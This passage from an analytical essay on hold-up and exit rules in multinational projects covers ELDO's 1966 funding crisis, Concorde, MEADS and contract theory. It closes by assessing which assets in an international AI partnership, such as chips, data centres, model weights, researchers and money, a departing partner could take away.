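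On 3 June Britain sent a second memorandum, refusing to help develop the proposed upgrade or to pay for the original programme beyond what it had already committed. When the ministers met again on 9 June, the Dutch delegate said that ELDO "seemed in danger of being torpedoed by that same government" which had talked the others into joining. He complained that Britain was leaving just when its own rocket was fully developed, and that the Netherlands had so far received very little from the programme.

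The US government also wanted Britain to stay in ELDO. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1966), sent on 10 June, said that the United States was seriously concerned about the threatened withdrawal and supported ELDO with Britain in it.

The ministers spent two closed sessions working out how to reduce Britain's share, and confirmed the result on 7 and 8 July. Britain dropped its threat and also joined the upgrade. Spending from 1967 onwards would be capped at 331 million units, which brought the expected total to 626 million, about three times the first estimate.

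### Who paid for the concession

The percentages below come from Krige and Russo, and the last column shows what each change would be worth if the members spent the full 331 million.

| Member | Share before | Share from January 1967 | Change in percentage points | Change in cost (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 38.79% | 27% | −11.79 | −39.0 |
| West Germany | 22.01% | 27% | +4.99 | +16.5 |
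| France | 23.93% | 25% | +1.07 | +3.5 |
| Italy | 9.78% | 12% | +2.22 | +7.3 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands together | 5.49% | 9% | +3.51 | +11.6 |
| Australia | Launch range, no cash share | Unchanged | – | – |

The concession was worth up to 39 million units to Britain, or about £14 million. If Britain had stopped paying, the others would have had to cover its entire old share of 128 million units and arrange for someone to build the first stage. So they conceded much less than they stood to lose, as the theory predicts.

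The members divided the burden unevenly. Germany and Italy each agreed to pay 23% more than before, while Belgium and the Netherlands together agreed to pay 64% more. France paid only 4% more, and it also got the launch base at Kourou, towards which the members were to contribute 25 million units. If they shared this on the new scale, the other members' contributions came to almost 19 million, about five times the rise in France's own bill. France also had the most believable alternative, a national rocket programme. It seems to have used Britain's crisis to improve its own terms.

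Italy agreed to pay more only if it got prime responsibility for the apogee stage, the small motor that moves a satellite into its final high orbit. This gave Italian industry work it wanted, and was easier for the other members to give than money. The ministers also agreed that every member should receive contracts worth at least 80% of what it paid in.

Australia did worst. Its senator had complained bitterly that the comparison of launch sites was unfair, and Britain, its traditional ally, supported its case but did not insist on it. Australia had been able to stop the British plan in December because it controlled Woomera, the only range in use. Once there was an alternative for the operational launches, it had little left to bargain with.

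Britain's smaller share didn't necessarily mean a smaller bill, because Britain had also agreed to help fund a larger programme. At Mulley's estimate of £158 million, finishing the original programme would have taken roughly 147 million of the 331 million units, leaving about 184 million for the upgrade and the new base. This calculation is rough because the estimates kept changing. Britain's old share of the 147 million would have been about 57 million units, while its new share of the full 331 million was 89 million.

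Britain expected to get most of its money back in contracts. Mulley told MPs in July that British firms would probably receive slightly more than 100% of the British contribution, after administrative costs (Hansard, 1966).

### Did Britain mean it?

Mulley insisted afterwards that the government had never intended to leave. When he repeated this in July, MPs cried out in disbelief. A member of his own party congratulated him on "a very smart piece of bargaining", a description that fits if the threat was a bluff.

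Butler disagrees with this reading, which he finds in both the official history and the newspapers of the time. The Cabinet papers show that ministers really had decided to leave. They changed course because they discovered very late that they might not be allowed to. Under the ELDO convention, a member could give notice after five years but could not withdraw before the end of any programme it had agreed to join. A Foreign Office lawyer had pointed this out in 1964, but no minister asked for a legal opinion in Cabinet until 6 June 1966, when the prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked whether Britain was bound by treaty. The second memorandum had gone out three days earlier.

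The Attorney General advised that Britain could not refuse arbitration and might lose, at a cost of £30 million to £50 million or more. Ministers met on 7 June and told Mulley to seek a lower contribution and a limit on spending instead.

The calculation above shows that Britain's threat to abandon the original programme was weak. At its old share, Britain still had 57 million units, or about £20 million, to pay. If losing the legal case would cost £40 million, leaving was cheaper only if Britain had less than an even chance of losing, even before counting the diplomatic damage. But its threat to stay out of the upgrade was credible, because nobody could oblige it to join.

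On the same rough figures, about 17 million of the 39 million units that Britain gained came from paying a smaller share of work it was probably already bound to fund. The other 22 million came from a smaller share of new work, which it was free to refuse. The partners may have conceded the 17 million unnecessarily. They told Britain that it had a legal duty to stay, and France threatened to go to the International Court, but they couldn't know what the Attorney General had told the Cabinet. Britain had also sent two increasingly blunt memoranda. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a government that really intends to leave but has found that it can't from one that still can.

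The case would also be hard to code in a dataset. Britain threatened to leave, stayed and won a concession, so a researcher would reasonably record a successful threat, even though the Cabinet would have considered it a failed attempt to leave.

The archives suggest that the timing the Dutch complained about had more to do with a new government looking for savings, after it had failed to get out of the Concorde agreement, than with hold-up. The timing certainly helped Britain, but if Britain had simply wanted to exploit its partners, it would have had no reason to try to leave altogether. It could extract a better deal mainly because it valued the launcher less than its partners did.

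Fairness probably mattered too. At the April conference the Dutch minister had already accepted that Britain's share was large and that the members would have to reconsider it for future programmes. The new figure of 27% was close to the 25% that Britain had originally meant to pay. The other members could regard the change as correcting an old imbalance, which is easier to defend at home than giving in to a threat. In April ELDO's secretary general had suggested instead that the others pay Britain's contribution for a year or two, in effect as an interest-free loan. Foreign Office officials found the idea so embarrassing that they didn't mention it to other departments.

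### What the concession bought

The July agreement included measures to discourage members from withdrawing and to ensure that any member that did withdraw would keep supplying its part of the rocket. The ministers also gave ELDO's central staff more control over contracts and appointed separate managers for each project. In November 1966 the rocket flew successfully with dummy upper stages, and for a few months the agreement seemed to have worked.

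But the concession didn't change the British government's view of the launcher, and according to Butler, Britain threatened to withdraw almost every year from 1966 to 1973. In April 1968 the Minister of Technology, Tony Benn, told Parliament that Britain no longer supported building a European launcher regardless of cost and benefit. The French minister called his statements "wrong as well as inexpedient". This is the danger described in the earlier calculation of repeated demands, although Britain was now asking to leave rather than asking for better terms.

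Smith (1969) reported in the *Spectator* article *Outlook misty* that Britain would leave as soon as it legally could, in 1971. Benn also wanted the partners to release Britain from its last two years of payments, about £10 million. In return, Britain would put that money and more into a single European organisation that concentrated on useful satellites. Benn was willing to let the partners take over Blue Streak at cost. In February 1969 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium declared that they wanted to complete a European rocket without Britain and Italy.

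The prospect of losing Britain had produced a month of crisis in 1966, but less than three years later four of the members could accept it. They had less reason to care because Britain's share was smaller, the first stage existed, and they could buy it. Italy had accepted a larger share in 1966 in return for the apogee stage, but this work did not make it a committed member, and by 1969 it leaned towards the British view that Europe should buy American launchers.

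The rocket never worked. The French second stage failed on its first two flights with live engines, which added more than £40 million to the cost. On the next flight, in November 1968, the German third stage cut out early and the Italian test satellite disappeared. Blue Streak performed perfectly every time. According to Daviddarling.info, the members cancelled the first launcher in 1970 and replaced it with an improved version, with France and Germany paying 90% of the cost. The new version flew once, on 5 November 1971, and failed.

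The 1966 agreement kept the partner whose stage worked, while the stages built by the other two main partners failed. Much of the trouble came from how the members had divided control. Before one test launch, engineers at Woomera noticed a small defect in the German stage that they could easily have repaired. But the stage belonged to the West German government, and the engineers feared being liable if it failed. West Germany sent its own people with tools, who needed four to six weeks of security checks before they could enter the site. In 1966 the ministers had focused mostly on who would pay, and dividing the costs differently couldn't fix the problem of divided control.

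The concession was reasonable given what the partners knew in July 1966. A test flight in May had gone fairly well, they badly wanted their own launcher, and they were giving up about 39 million units to avoid having to find 128 million. Britain had forecast that the launcher would be late, expensive and uncompetitive, which in hindsight was, if anything, too optimistic. If the members had let Britain leave and the project had collapsed, they would have saved most of the money they spent after 1966.

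ELDO never produced a rocket that could reliably put satellites into orbit, according to SpaceNews, and the governments replaced it in the mid-1970s with the European Space Agency. But they had also begun to plan a larger launcher, Europa-3, whose first stage became the basis for Ariane, the rocket that gave Europe its own way into orbit. Ariane did not use the British stage that the partners had paid to keep in 1966.

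## Can exit rules and ownership terms limit hold-up?

ELDO's convention barred members from leaving a programme they had agreed to join, yet Britain threatened to leave and got a discount. Partners starting a new project can try to write better rules, but both free exit and a ban on exit have drawbacks. If members can leave freely, a weak government can join without fearing that the majority will later turn the project against it, but every member can threaten to leave whenever it wants better terms. A ban makes members that have built factories safer, but it forces a member that loses a vote to accept whatever the others decide.

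### Why weak members ask for a right to leave

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans use a simple model to show why a weak state would insist on a legal right to leave an organisation. Suppose the organisation's initial policies are worth 30 to its dominant members and 10 to the weak state. Once the weak state has joined, the dominant members can change the policies to benefit themselves at its expense. If it left without a legal right to, it would lose 5, mostly through legal trouble and damage to its reputation.

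| Weak state's protection | Dominant members take | Weak state ends up with | Dominant members end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | −5 | 45 |
| Free right to leave | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Veto | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The weak state can foresee the outcome in the first row, so it won't join without some protection. The dominant members would rather offer it a right to leave than a veto, which would leave them with 10 less. In the model, the right to leave makes joining only just worthwhile, but in practice the other members would probably not take everything.

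The weak state can also use the same right against the dominant members. Suppose it could leave with something worth 4 at the others' expense, such as know-how the project paid for. The dominant members must then let it keep at least 4, so they can take at most 6. If it could leave with more than 10, it would leave whatever they offered, and they would have no reason to grant the right.

The data fit the idea that exit clauses compensate for the lack of a veto. Daßler and colleagues compared the founding treaties of 264 international organisations:

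| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Weighted votes usually favour powerful states, so weak members have the most to fear from them. After controlling for subject area, differences in power and other factors, the predicted chance of an exit clause was almost 70% when decisions didn't require unanimity and about 40% when they did. If founders wanted exit clauses only as protection against bad luck, the voting rule should make little difference. But founders choose the voting and exit rules together, and Daßler and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other.

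*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* gives an example from the design of the International Monetary Fund in 1944. An adviser to the US State Department noted that small nations could withdraw if the Fund neglected their interests. He thought this would restrain the countries with the most votes.

Article 50 of the EU treaty, which lets a member leave two years after giving notice, has a similar history. Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, points out that the EU had no such clause while its members could veto most decisions. When a convention drafted one in 2002 and 2003, the EU was taking many more decisions by qualified majority, and ten mostly poorer countries were about to join.

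Huysmans classified 94 delegates to the convention by whether they supported an unconditional right to leave. Delegates from the poorest countries were 54 percentage points more likely to support it than delegates from countries in the middle, and delegates from the richest were 46 points more likely. Another 95 delegates expressed no clear position. When he assumed they were all in favour, the effect for the poorest countries fell to 32 points but remained significant.

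Critics often object that members will use exit clauses for blackmail. Before Britain's 2016 referendum, its prime minister, David Cameron, won the right to limit welfare payments to immigrants if Britain stayed. Huysmans suggests that Cameron may have called the vote partly to extract concessions, although party politics could also explain his decision. The concession didn't persuade enough voters, and Britain chose to leave.

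### When a right to leave harms the members that have it

Bednar (2006) argues in *Valuing Exit Options* that a moderately good alternative to membership can make every member of a union worse off. In her model, members can't see exactly how much the others contribute, so each is tempted to hold something back. They deter this by threatening to contribute less for a while whenever the results look bad. This punishment also hurts the members that impose it, and a member with an alternative may prefer to leave.

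Suppose that membership is worth 100 in normal times and 60 when a punishment begins. Milder punishments could raise the second figure to 80 at most. These numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern that Bednar derives:

| Value of leaving | What happens | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full punishment still works | 100 |
| 70 | Members must soften the punishment, so they hold back more | Perhaps 90 |
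| 85 | No punishment is mild enough to keep members in | 85 |
| 110 | Members are better off apart | 110 |

In the two middle rows, members would gain by giving up their right to leave. In Bednar's example, three members each hold back a ninth of their contribution. Under her formula, halving the punishment would double that to two ninths. She concludes that members should make leaving as difficult as possible if a thriving union is better than their alternatives.

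The members in her model are identical, however, so no majority exploits a minority. Daßler and colleagues model exploitation but not shirking, and a joint project may well have both. A right to leave is probably most useful early on, when members have invested little and don't yet know how the majority will behave. It does the most damage later, when one departure would strand the others' factories. This suggests letting members leave at agreed points, such as the end of a design phase, and holding them to their commitments in between.

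### Concorde's missing break clause

The governments that launched Concorde made no such arrangement. Their agreement of 29 November 1962, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has seven short articles. Britain and France would share the work, spending and sales revenue equally, supervised by a standing committee of officials. The agreement has no end date or spending limit, and no provision for settling disputes or for one side to withdraw.

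In July 1962 the draft Anglo-French agreement covered only feasibility studies, for which the Treasury allowed £50,000. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) reports that it had become an agreement to design an aircraft by early November, and to design and produce one by the end of that month. The two countries expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million, so Britain's half would have been £75 million to £85 million.

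A Labour government took office in October 1964 and wanted to cancel. It announced within ten days that it wished to re-examine the project, which infuriated the French. In November the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, gave his colleagues five options:

- break the treaty and accept the political damage
- persuade the French to switch to a £3 million research programme
- renegotiate, so that the two countries built only two prototypes
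- bring in Germany and Italy
- propose a joint project with the United States.

None of these came to anything, and in January 1965 Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would stand by the treaty.

Jenkins told MPs that the treaty provided for no indemnities if a country ended the project, and that contractors' cancellation charges depended on their own contracts (Hansard (1964)). But because it was a treaty rather than a commercial agreement, ministers feared that France could win heavy damages. According to *A Treaty too Far* (Johnman and Lynch (2002)), the argument was that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing.

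Legal advice kept later British governments from leaving on their own. According to Owen, Britain could leave only if both countries agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. France could therefore keep Britain in the project by disagreeing. In early 1974 a joint committee of officials concluded that the market had virtually disappeared and the aircraft made no commercial sense. That July the two governments decided to finish the 16 aircraft already in hand and build no more.

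Concorde cost British taxpayers about £880 million. Much of the increase over the original estimate came from design changes, devaluation and inflation. Even if a court had made Britain pay that entire estimate, £170 million, as damages in 1964, leaving would almost certainly have been cheaper than staying, although nobody could have known this then. The lack of a break clause protected France's investment from a British departure, but it also helped keep both countries in a project that their own officials eventually called unviable.

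In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the decision to go straight to completing the aircraft without points at which either country could withdraw. The same year a minister confirmed that the treaty also set no level of cost increase at which the aircraft would count as a redesign (Hansard, 1973).

### Notice periods and withdrawal charges

A notice period makes a departing member keep paying and working for a fixed time after it announces its exit. In the launcher example, A would have to spend 150 million euros to replace B midway through the project. If a year's notice let A find a replacement for 90 million, the most A would pay to keep B would fall by 60 million. Notice therefore weakens the bargaining position of a member that is hard to replace quickly, but it has much less effect on one whose knowledge nobody could replace in five years.

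A member that has given notice to leave may do only the minimum required, and no treaty can readily stop it from moving its best engineers to another project. It can also use the notice period to bargain, as the United States did with the Universal Postal Union. A notice period can therefore make it easier to threaten to leave, since a government can give notice and withdraw it before the period ends.

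One remedy is to keep some obligations binding after a member leaves. A state can leave the International Criminal Court with a year's notice, but Daßler and colleagues note that it cannot escape cases already under way. A joint project could similarly hold a departing member to its share of every contract signed before it gave notice.

Withdrawal charges compensate the remaining members directly. Suppose B would gain 30 by leaving and the others would lose 60. With a charge of 60, leaving would make B 30 worse off, so its threat to leave isn't believable and the others have no reason to pay it to stay. If B would gain 80 by leaving, it would pay the charge and go, which is the right outcome because B gains more than the others lose.

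But the partners have to set the exit charge before they know how much harm a departure will cause. If the charge is too low, members can still use the threat of leaving as leverage. If it is too high, it traps a member that should leave, and the others may treat that member badly because they would profit from its departure. Daßler and colleagues suggest special exit penalties for powerful members, whose withdrawal does the most damage, but those members also have the most influence over the rules and may well refuse.

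### What it cost the United States to leave MEADS

Unlike Concorde, MEADS had an agreed spending limit and an end date. The United States, Germany and Italy capped design and development spending at $4 billion in a memorandum that took effect in 2005. The United States paid 58%, Germany 25% and Italy 17%, according to SpaceNews.

By early 2011 the programme was late and needed more money. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011) considered three options:

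| Option | Further US cost | What the United States would get |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Contractors' termination costs | Nothing more |
| Pay up to the agreed ceiling | About $804 million | Finished prototypes, test results and limited integration |
| Complete development | At least $1,778 million, plus about $800 million for US certification and integration | A system that could enter production in 2018 at the earliest |

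The third row adds the $804 million to the programme office's estimate of $974 million for the extra work, which the Pentagon's own cost analysts put at $1.16 billion. The United States had already spent $1.5 billion and chose to pay up to the ceiling and then leave. Defense Daily's *DoD To Let MEADS Program ‘Run Out,’ Budget Official Says* reported that, according to the Pentagon's comptroller, Robert Hale, the programme would run out so that the United States didn't "incur any termination liability".

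The official fact sheet gave no figure for the termination costs. *$2B Plus Cost Rise Doomed MEADS* (2011) put them at up to $1 billion. If the United States had owed all of that, paying $804 million for working prototypes would have been the better choice. If the $1 billion covered all three countries and they split it in the usual proportions, the American share would have been $580 million. Stopping at once would then have saved $224 million, and the decision would have depended on the value of the prototypes and of good relations with Germany and Italy.

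The United States paid its full share of development partly because of the termination costs, so they gave Germany and Italy some protection. But the United States owed nothing if it then declined to buy the system, and Germany and Italy lost the customer whose orders would have made production much cheaper. An exit charge that covers only one phase of a project does little to protect partners who invested in the hope of reaching the next phase.

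The agreement also depended on legislators who had not signed it. In 2012 the House of Representatives and a Senate committee backed bills that rejected the Pentagon's request for $400.9 million for the final year. SpaceNews reported that Germany and Italy might argue that failing to pay amounted to withdrawing from the memorandum. Congress provided $381 million in March 2013, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Germany chose MEADS for its air defences in 2015 but later abandoned the plan.

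### Terms that keep the project working after an exit

A project can also require a departing member to keep supplying its part, or to hand over the drawings and tools needed to make it. ELDO's members adopted such a rule in 1966. This kind of rule weakens the bargaining position of a member that is the only source of a component, because the others no longer have to choose between meeting its demands and stopping work.

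The duty works best for a finished product. Drawings don't contain everything the engineers know, and a supplier that has left has little reason to correct faults or improve the design. The price can also become a new form of hold-up unless the members fix it in advance. A government might withhold export licences on national security grounds, and its former partners could do little about it.

Shared ownership stops one member from taking away a common asset. Britain and France jointly owned Concorde's development aircraft, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard's *Concorde sonic bangs*). But neither country could have done much with a half share in a prototype. The treaty had no provision for one country to continue alone (Hansard (1974)). If every use needs both owners' consent, each can still block the other, and both have less reason to invest in the asset.

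For designs and software, partners can avoid hold-up by giving every partner the right to use the shared work without asking the others, so that no one can block the rest by withholding permission. But a departing partner can then take a copy, which improves its outside option and may help a competitor. The partners have to decide whether they are more worried about someone blocking the project or copying the work.

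Duplicate production gives the project a second source for the same part. In the earlier three-member example, a substitute for B cut B's share from 45 to 28.3, so A and C together would pay up to 16.7 to create one. But if B stays, the substitute produces nothing extra, and the group has spent money only to change how it divides the gains. That makes sense for the group as a whole only if the substitute also prevents costly breakdowns or makes others more willing to invest.

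Concorde's two final assembly lines, one in Britain and one in France, added expense without protecting either country from hold-up by the other. According to Owen, the countries didn't duplicate the production of parts. Each line depended on parts from the other country, so neither country could have built the aircraft by itself. Having two lines may still have suited both governments, since they wanted jobs.

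### Hostages and equal exposure

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson proposed that a partner could support its promise by giving a hostage, meaning something it would lose if it broke the agreement. In the test facility example, A would lose 50 million of its 60 million euros if B cancelled. If B gives a hostage it values at 50 million euros, it has to take A's loss into account before cancelling.

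A good hostage is valuable to the partner that gives it but not to the one that holds it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally must send one as a hostage. He should send the less beautiful one, because her captors will be less tempted to find an excuse to keep her. Unless a neutral party holds it, a cash deposit is a poor hostage because the partner holding it will be tempted to find an excuse to keep it.

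In a joint project, a specialised factory can serve as a hostage. It loses most of its value if its owner leaves, and the other members can't seize it. If each member builds one, each has something to lose by leaving. The exchange of Soyuz and Crew Dragon seats has a similar effect, because a country that stopped flying the other's astronauts could expect to lose its seats on the other's spacecraft.

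Hostages can lose their value at different times, as Britain's did in ELDO after it finished its rocket stage. Members can reduce this problem by scheduling their investments so that nobody finishes long before the others, but delays will often upset the schedule. Hostages also make it more expensive to abandon a project that should end.

Chad Rector, in *Federations* (2009), applies a related idea to states. Some countries would gain from a customs union or an alliance but refuse to join because they would come to depend on it more than their partners, who could then exploit them. Rector argues that a federation can solve this problem because its common institutions make leaving hard for the less dependent members too. The states then depend on one another more equally, so the weaker ones can invest with less risk of being exploited.

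His cases include the creation of Australia, which New Zealand decided not to join, and the roles of Prussia and Buenos Aires in forming Germany and Argentina. He also examines failed unions in East Africa and the Caribbean. Historical cases can't show how often the mechanism works, and nationalism and fear of outsiders also influenced the outcomes. Federations also have courts, taxes and armies, which the members of a rocket project would never create just to support the project.

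The members of a project can ask the least exposed partner to invest more in things that only the project can use, which lowers that partner's leverage. This also addresses a problem Urpelainen identified, that states can't believe each other's claims about how vulnerable they are. A new factory is easier to verify than such a claim. Equal exposure doesn't ensure good decisions, though. Britain and France were about equally committed to Concorde, and that made it harder for either to stop.

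### Can a contract restore the incentive to invest?

All these terms are meant to weaken threats. Some economists have instead looked for a contract that makes threats harmless by giving each partner the right incentive to invest. Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein showed in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (1996) that a very simple contract can sometimes do this, even if the partners later renegotiate it.

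Suppose A will test engines for B, which will need either 10 or 30 tests, with equal probability. A can improve its facility to save 1 million euros per test. The expected saving is 20 million, so A should make the improvement if it costs less than that. Without a contract, the two would bargain over everything later, and A would keep only half of the saving, or 10 million on average.

Now suppose they sign an enforceable contract for 20 tests at a fixed price. They will renegotiate once they know the real number and split any gain equally.

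| Tests needed | Saving A can count on under the contract | A's half of the change from renegotiating | A's total gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 million | −5 million | 15 million |
| 30 | 20 million | +5 million | 25 million |
| Average | 20 million | 0 | 20 million |

A now keeps, on average, the full value of its improvement, so it invests efficiently. The number of tests in the contract can turn out to be wrong, as long as it is right on average, so that A's excessive reward in one case offsets its insufficient reward in the other. Under stricter conditions, a contract enforced by a court order to perform can work even when both partners invest.

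Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch found an important exception in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999). Suppose that A's improvement makes each useful test worth 1 million more to B instead of lowering A's own costs. The expected benefit is again 20 million. Without a contract, A gets half, or 10 million. With the contract for 20 tests, B is already entitled to most of the benefit at the fixed price. If B needs only 10 tests, A gains nothing. If B needs 30, A gets 5 million, which is half the benefit of the extra 10 tests. A's average gain falls to 2.5 million, so the contract is worse than having none.

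Che and Hausch proved more generally that, when investments mostly benefit the other side and the partners can't rule out renegotiation, no contract improves on having none. Many investments in joint projects mostly benefit the other partners. For example, a country that makes its rocket stage lighter allows its partners' satellite to be heavier, but may gain little from the change. The theory may be too pessimistic about how people behave, however, since Hoppe and Schmitz found that option contracts increased such investments in the laboratory.

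In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a broader challenge to a common justification for incomplete contracts, that the partners can't describe the future in advance. They pointed out that in the same models, the partners can work out what the future will be worth to them, since they decide how much to invest on that basis. Two countries may not be able to describe the engine they will need in eight years, but they can agree now on what to do if it turns out to be worth 100 or 60 to the buyer, and describe the engine later.

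The buyer may claim that an engine worth 100 is worth only 60. To deter this, the contract could let the seller challenge the claim. The buyer would then pay a fine and choose whether to buy the engine at 80. If the buyer accepts, this shows that it lied, and the seller receives the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine too. Because a dishonest buyer would accept and an honest one would refuse, no buyer has a reason to lie.

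Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that such procedures depend on the partners not renegotiating. A buyer whose engine is worth 100 might refuse to pay 80 because it expects new talks to lower the price, so its refusal doesn't show that the engine is worth less than 80. They also gave an example in which the best contract becomes no better than having no contract as the number of possible future products grows. Maskin and Tirole had argued that a cleverer contract can survive renegotiation if the partners dislike risk. The dispute is largely about whether partners can bind themselves never to reopen a deal.

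Companies might partly achieve this by giving a third party the right to collect the fines. Governments can hardly do so, because they can amend their treaties if they all agree. Hart and Moore's assumption therefore fits projects between states better than projects between companies. Maskin and Tirole are still right that an unpredictable future doesn't by itself explain why contracts fail. The Concorde treaty had no spending limit, even though a limit would have been easy to describe and the Treasury had warned about the financial uncertainties before Britain signed.

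## Which assets in an AI project tie a partner in, and which can it take away?

The governments behind ELDO and Concorde wrote their terms for factories, test stands and airframes, which mostly stay where their owners built them. If a partner leaves and withdraws its factory from the project, the others lose the use of it and may have to stop work. An AI project needs buildings and machines too, but it also depends on files that a partner could copy onto a few disks. If a partner leaves with a copy, the others can keep using the originals, but they no longer have sole possession of what the files contain.

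### Scarcity and specificity

Chips and electricity are both scarce. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) are queuing for a grid connection in the United States, and a new AI campus can wait years for power. But an asset can be scarce without being specific to the project. A company that falls out with its partner can resell its chips or ship them elsewhere, whereas it can't move a site and its grid connection.

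Suppose a company spends $30 billion on an AI data centre in another country and then has to leave (in billions of dollars, with made-up values):

| | Cost | Value after leaving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Buildings, cooling and grid connection | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The buildings cost half as much as the chips but account for twice the loss. If the host country blocks export of the chips, the company loses $28 billion, so the chips are mobile only if their owner can get them through customs. The loss on the buildings could be much smaller than $8 billion if other AI companies want sites in the same country, because the owner can sell to one of them. In that case the connection is immobile but not specific to any one partner.

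Scarcity, unlike specificity, mainly helps whoever controls the next delivery.

### Factories, chips and data centres

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the leading AI chips. If the Netherlands left a coalition, it would keep ASML's factory, and the machines already in Taiwan would stay there. Those machines still need spare parts and service, so ASML keeps some control after the sale. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable the machines remotely.

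TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, more than four years later, even though it was an experienced company and could buy its lithography machines. Replacing ASML, which makes those machines, would probably take more than a decade.

A partner may own a factory that it cannot take away. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* notes that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker backed by the UAE, makes classified chips for the American military in New York and Vermont. In a dispute, the UAE could try to sell its shares, but it could hardly move the factories.

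Legal and physical control of chips can easily end up with different governments. US export rules cover the buyer as well as the chip. According to Mondaq, guidance from May 2026 confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China, even if the chips are going to Singapore or the UAE. But once the chips are in a building, the government that controls the territory can decide who enters. A host that leaves the project could therefore keep the chips it has but lose the supply of new ones.

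Data centres are the hardest of these assets to take away, and how quickly the other partners can replace one depends on the country. The UAE and its partners announced the first data centre of their Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts (MW) were almost finished by October 2026. That is about 17 months, in a country where state-backed bodies plan the power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, as The National explains.

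### Weights, methods, people and money

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Trade-secret law and contracts protect the weights, but neither can retrieve a copy from a government that refuses to give it back. In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but four months later it said it would not enforce the rule. In practice, control depends on who can access the servers that hold the weights. A project can let partners use a model without giving them the weights, so that a partner that leaves loses access the same day.

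The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed in November 2026, lists software and knowledge among the "sensitive technologies" its signatories want to protect from theft and illicit transfer. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no penalty for a signatory that takes either.

Unpublished methods are harder to copy than weights, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads, but they are easier to rediscover. OpenAI released a preview of its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

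Nobody owns the researchers, and rival AI companies compete for each other's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. That month three researchers who had left Google DeepMind to set up OpenAI's Zurich office moved together to Meta. Such researchers' skills are scarce but not very specific to any one project. A government that leaves a coalition can't recall its best engineers as easily as its officials, because the engineers may prefer to stay where the chips are.

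A partner can copy a stock of training data as easily as it can copy weights, but it stops getting new data from people using the service once it loses access. Data can also bring legal trouble. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and to destroy the pirated files.

Money is the easiest contribution to stop and, once spent, among the hardest to recover. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. It could withhold next year's instalment, but whatever it has already put into American data centres is in American territory. Losing the money would hurt the other partners less if other investors were willing to replace it. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government,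 investment*, reported that funds in the region were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

The replacement times in this table are rough estimates, apart from those based on the dates above.

| Asset | Where it is | Control in law | Control in fact | Can a leaver take it? | Time to replace | Evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and lithography machines | Mainly Taiwan and the Netherlands | Owner, subject to export licences | Host state, and suppliers of parts and service | Only if they are on its territory | 4–5 years for a factory, over 10 for ASML | UAE Embassy |
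| Chips | In data centres | Owner, subject to US export rules | Whoever controls the building | Yes, if it holds them, but not future supply | Months to 2 years | Mondaq; Tom's Hardware |
| Data centres and power | Fixed sites | Owner, under the host's law | Host state | Only if it is the host | 1–2 years in the UAE, often longer in the US | The National; El Colombiano |
| Model weights | Servers, in any number of copies | Developer | Anyone with access to the files | Yes, as a copy | None if the others keep a copy, but they can't restore secrecy | US weights rule (2025); Tulsa Today |
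| Unpublished methods | Staff and internal documents | Developer | Staff | Partly | The others keep them; rivals may need months to rediscover them | DeepSeek's R1 (2025); Tulsa Today |
| Researchers | Wherever they choose to work | Nobody | The researchers | Only those willing to go | Months to hire, perhaps years to train | Meta's hiring from OpenAI (2025) |
| Data | Servers | Owners and privacy law | Anyone with access | Stored data yes, new user data no | Weeks to years | Anthropic settlement (2025); Tulsa Today |
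| Money | With the investor until paid | Investor, then recipient | The same | Future payments only | Weeks to months if other investors are willing | Tom's Hardware; Lee |

On this evidence, a partner that contributes land, buildings and power is tied to the project much more tightly than one that contributes money in yearly instalments. A partner that gets a copy of the model weights is hardly tied at all, unless it needs the other partners' chips to run them.

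### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

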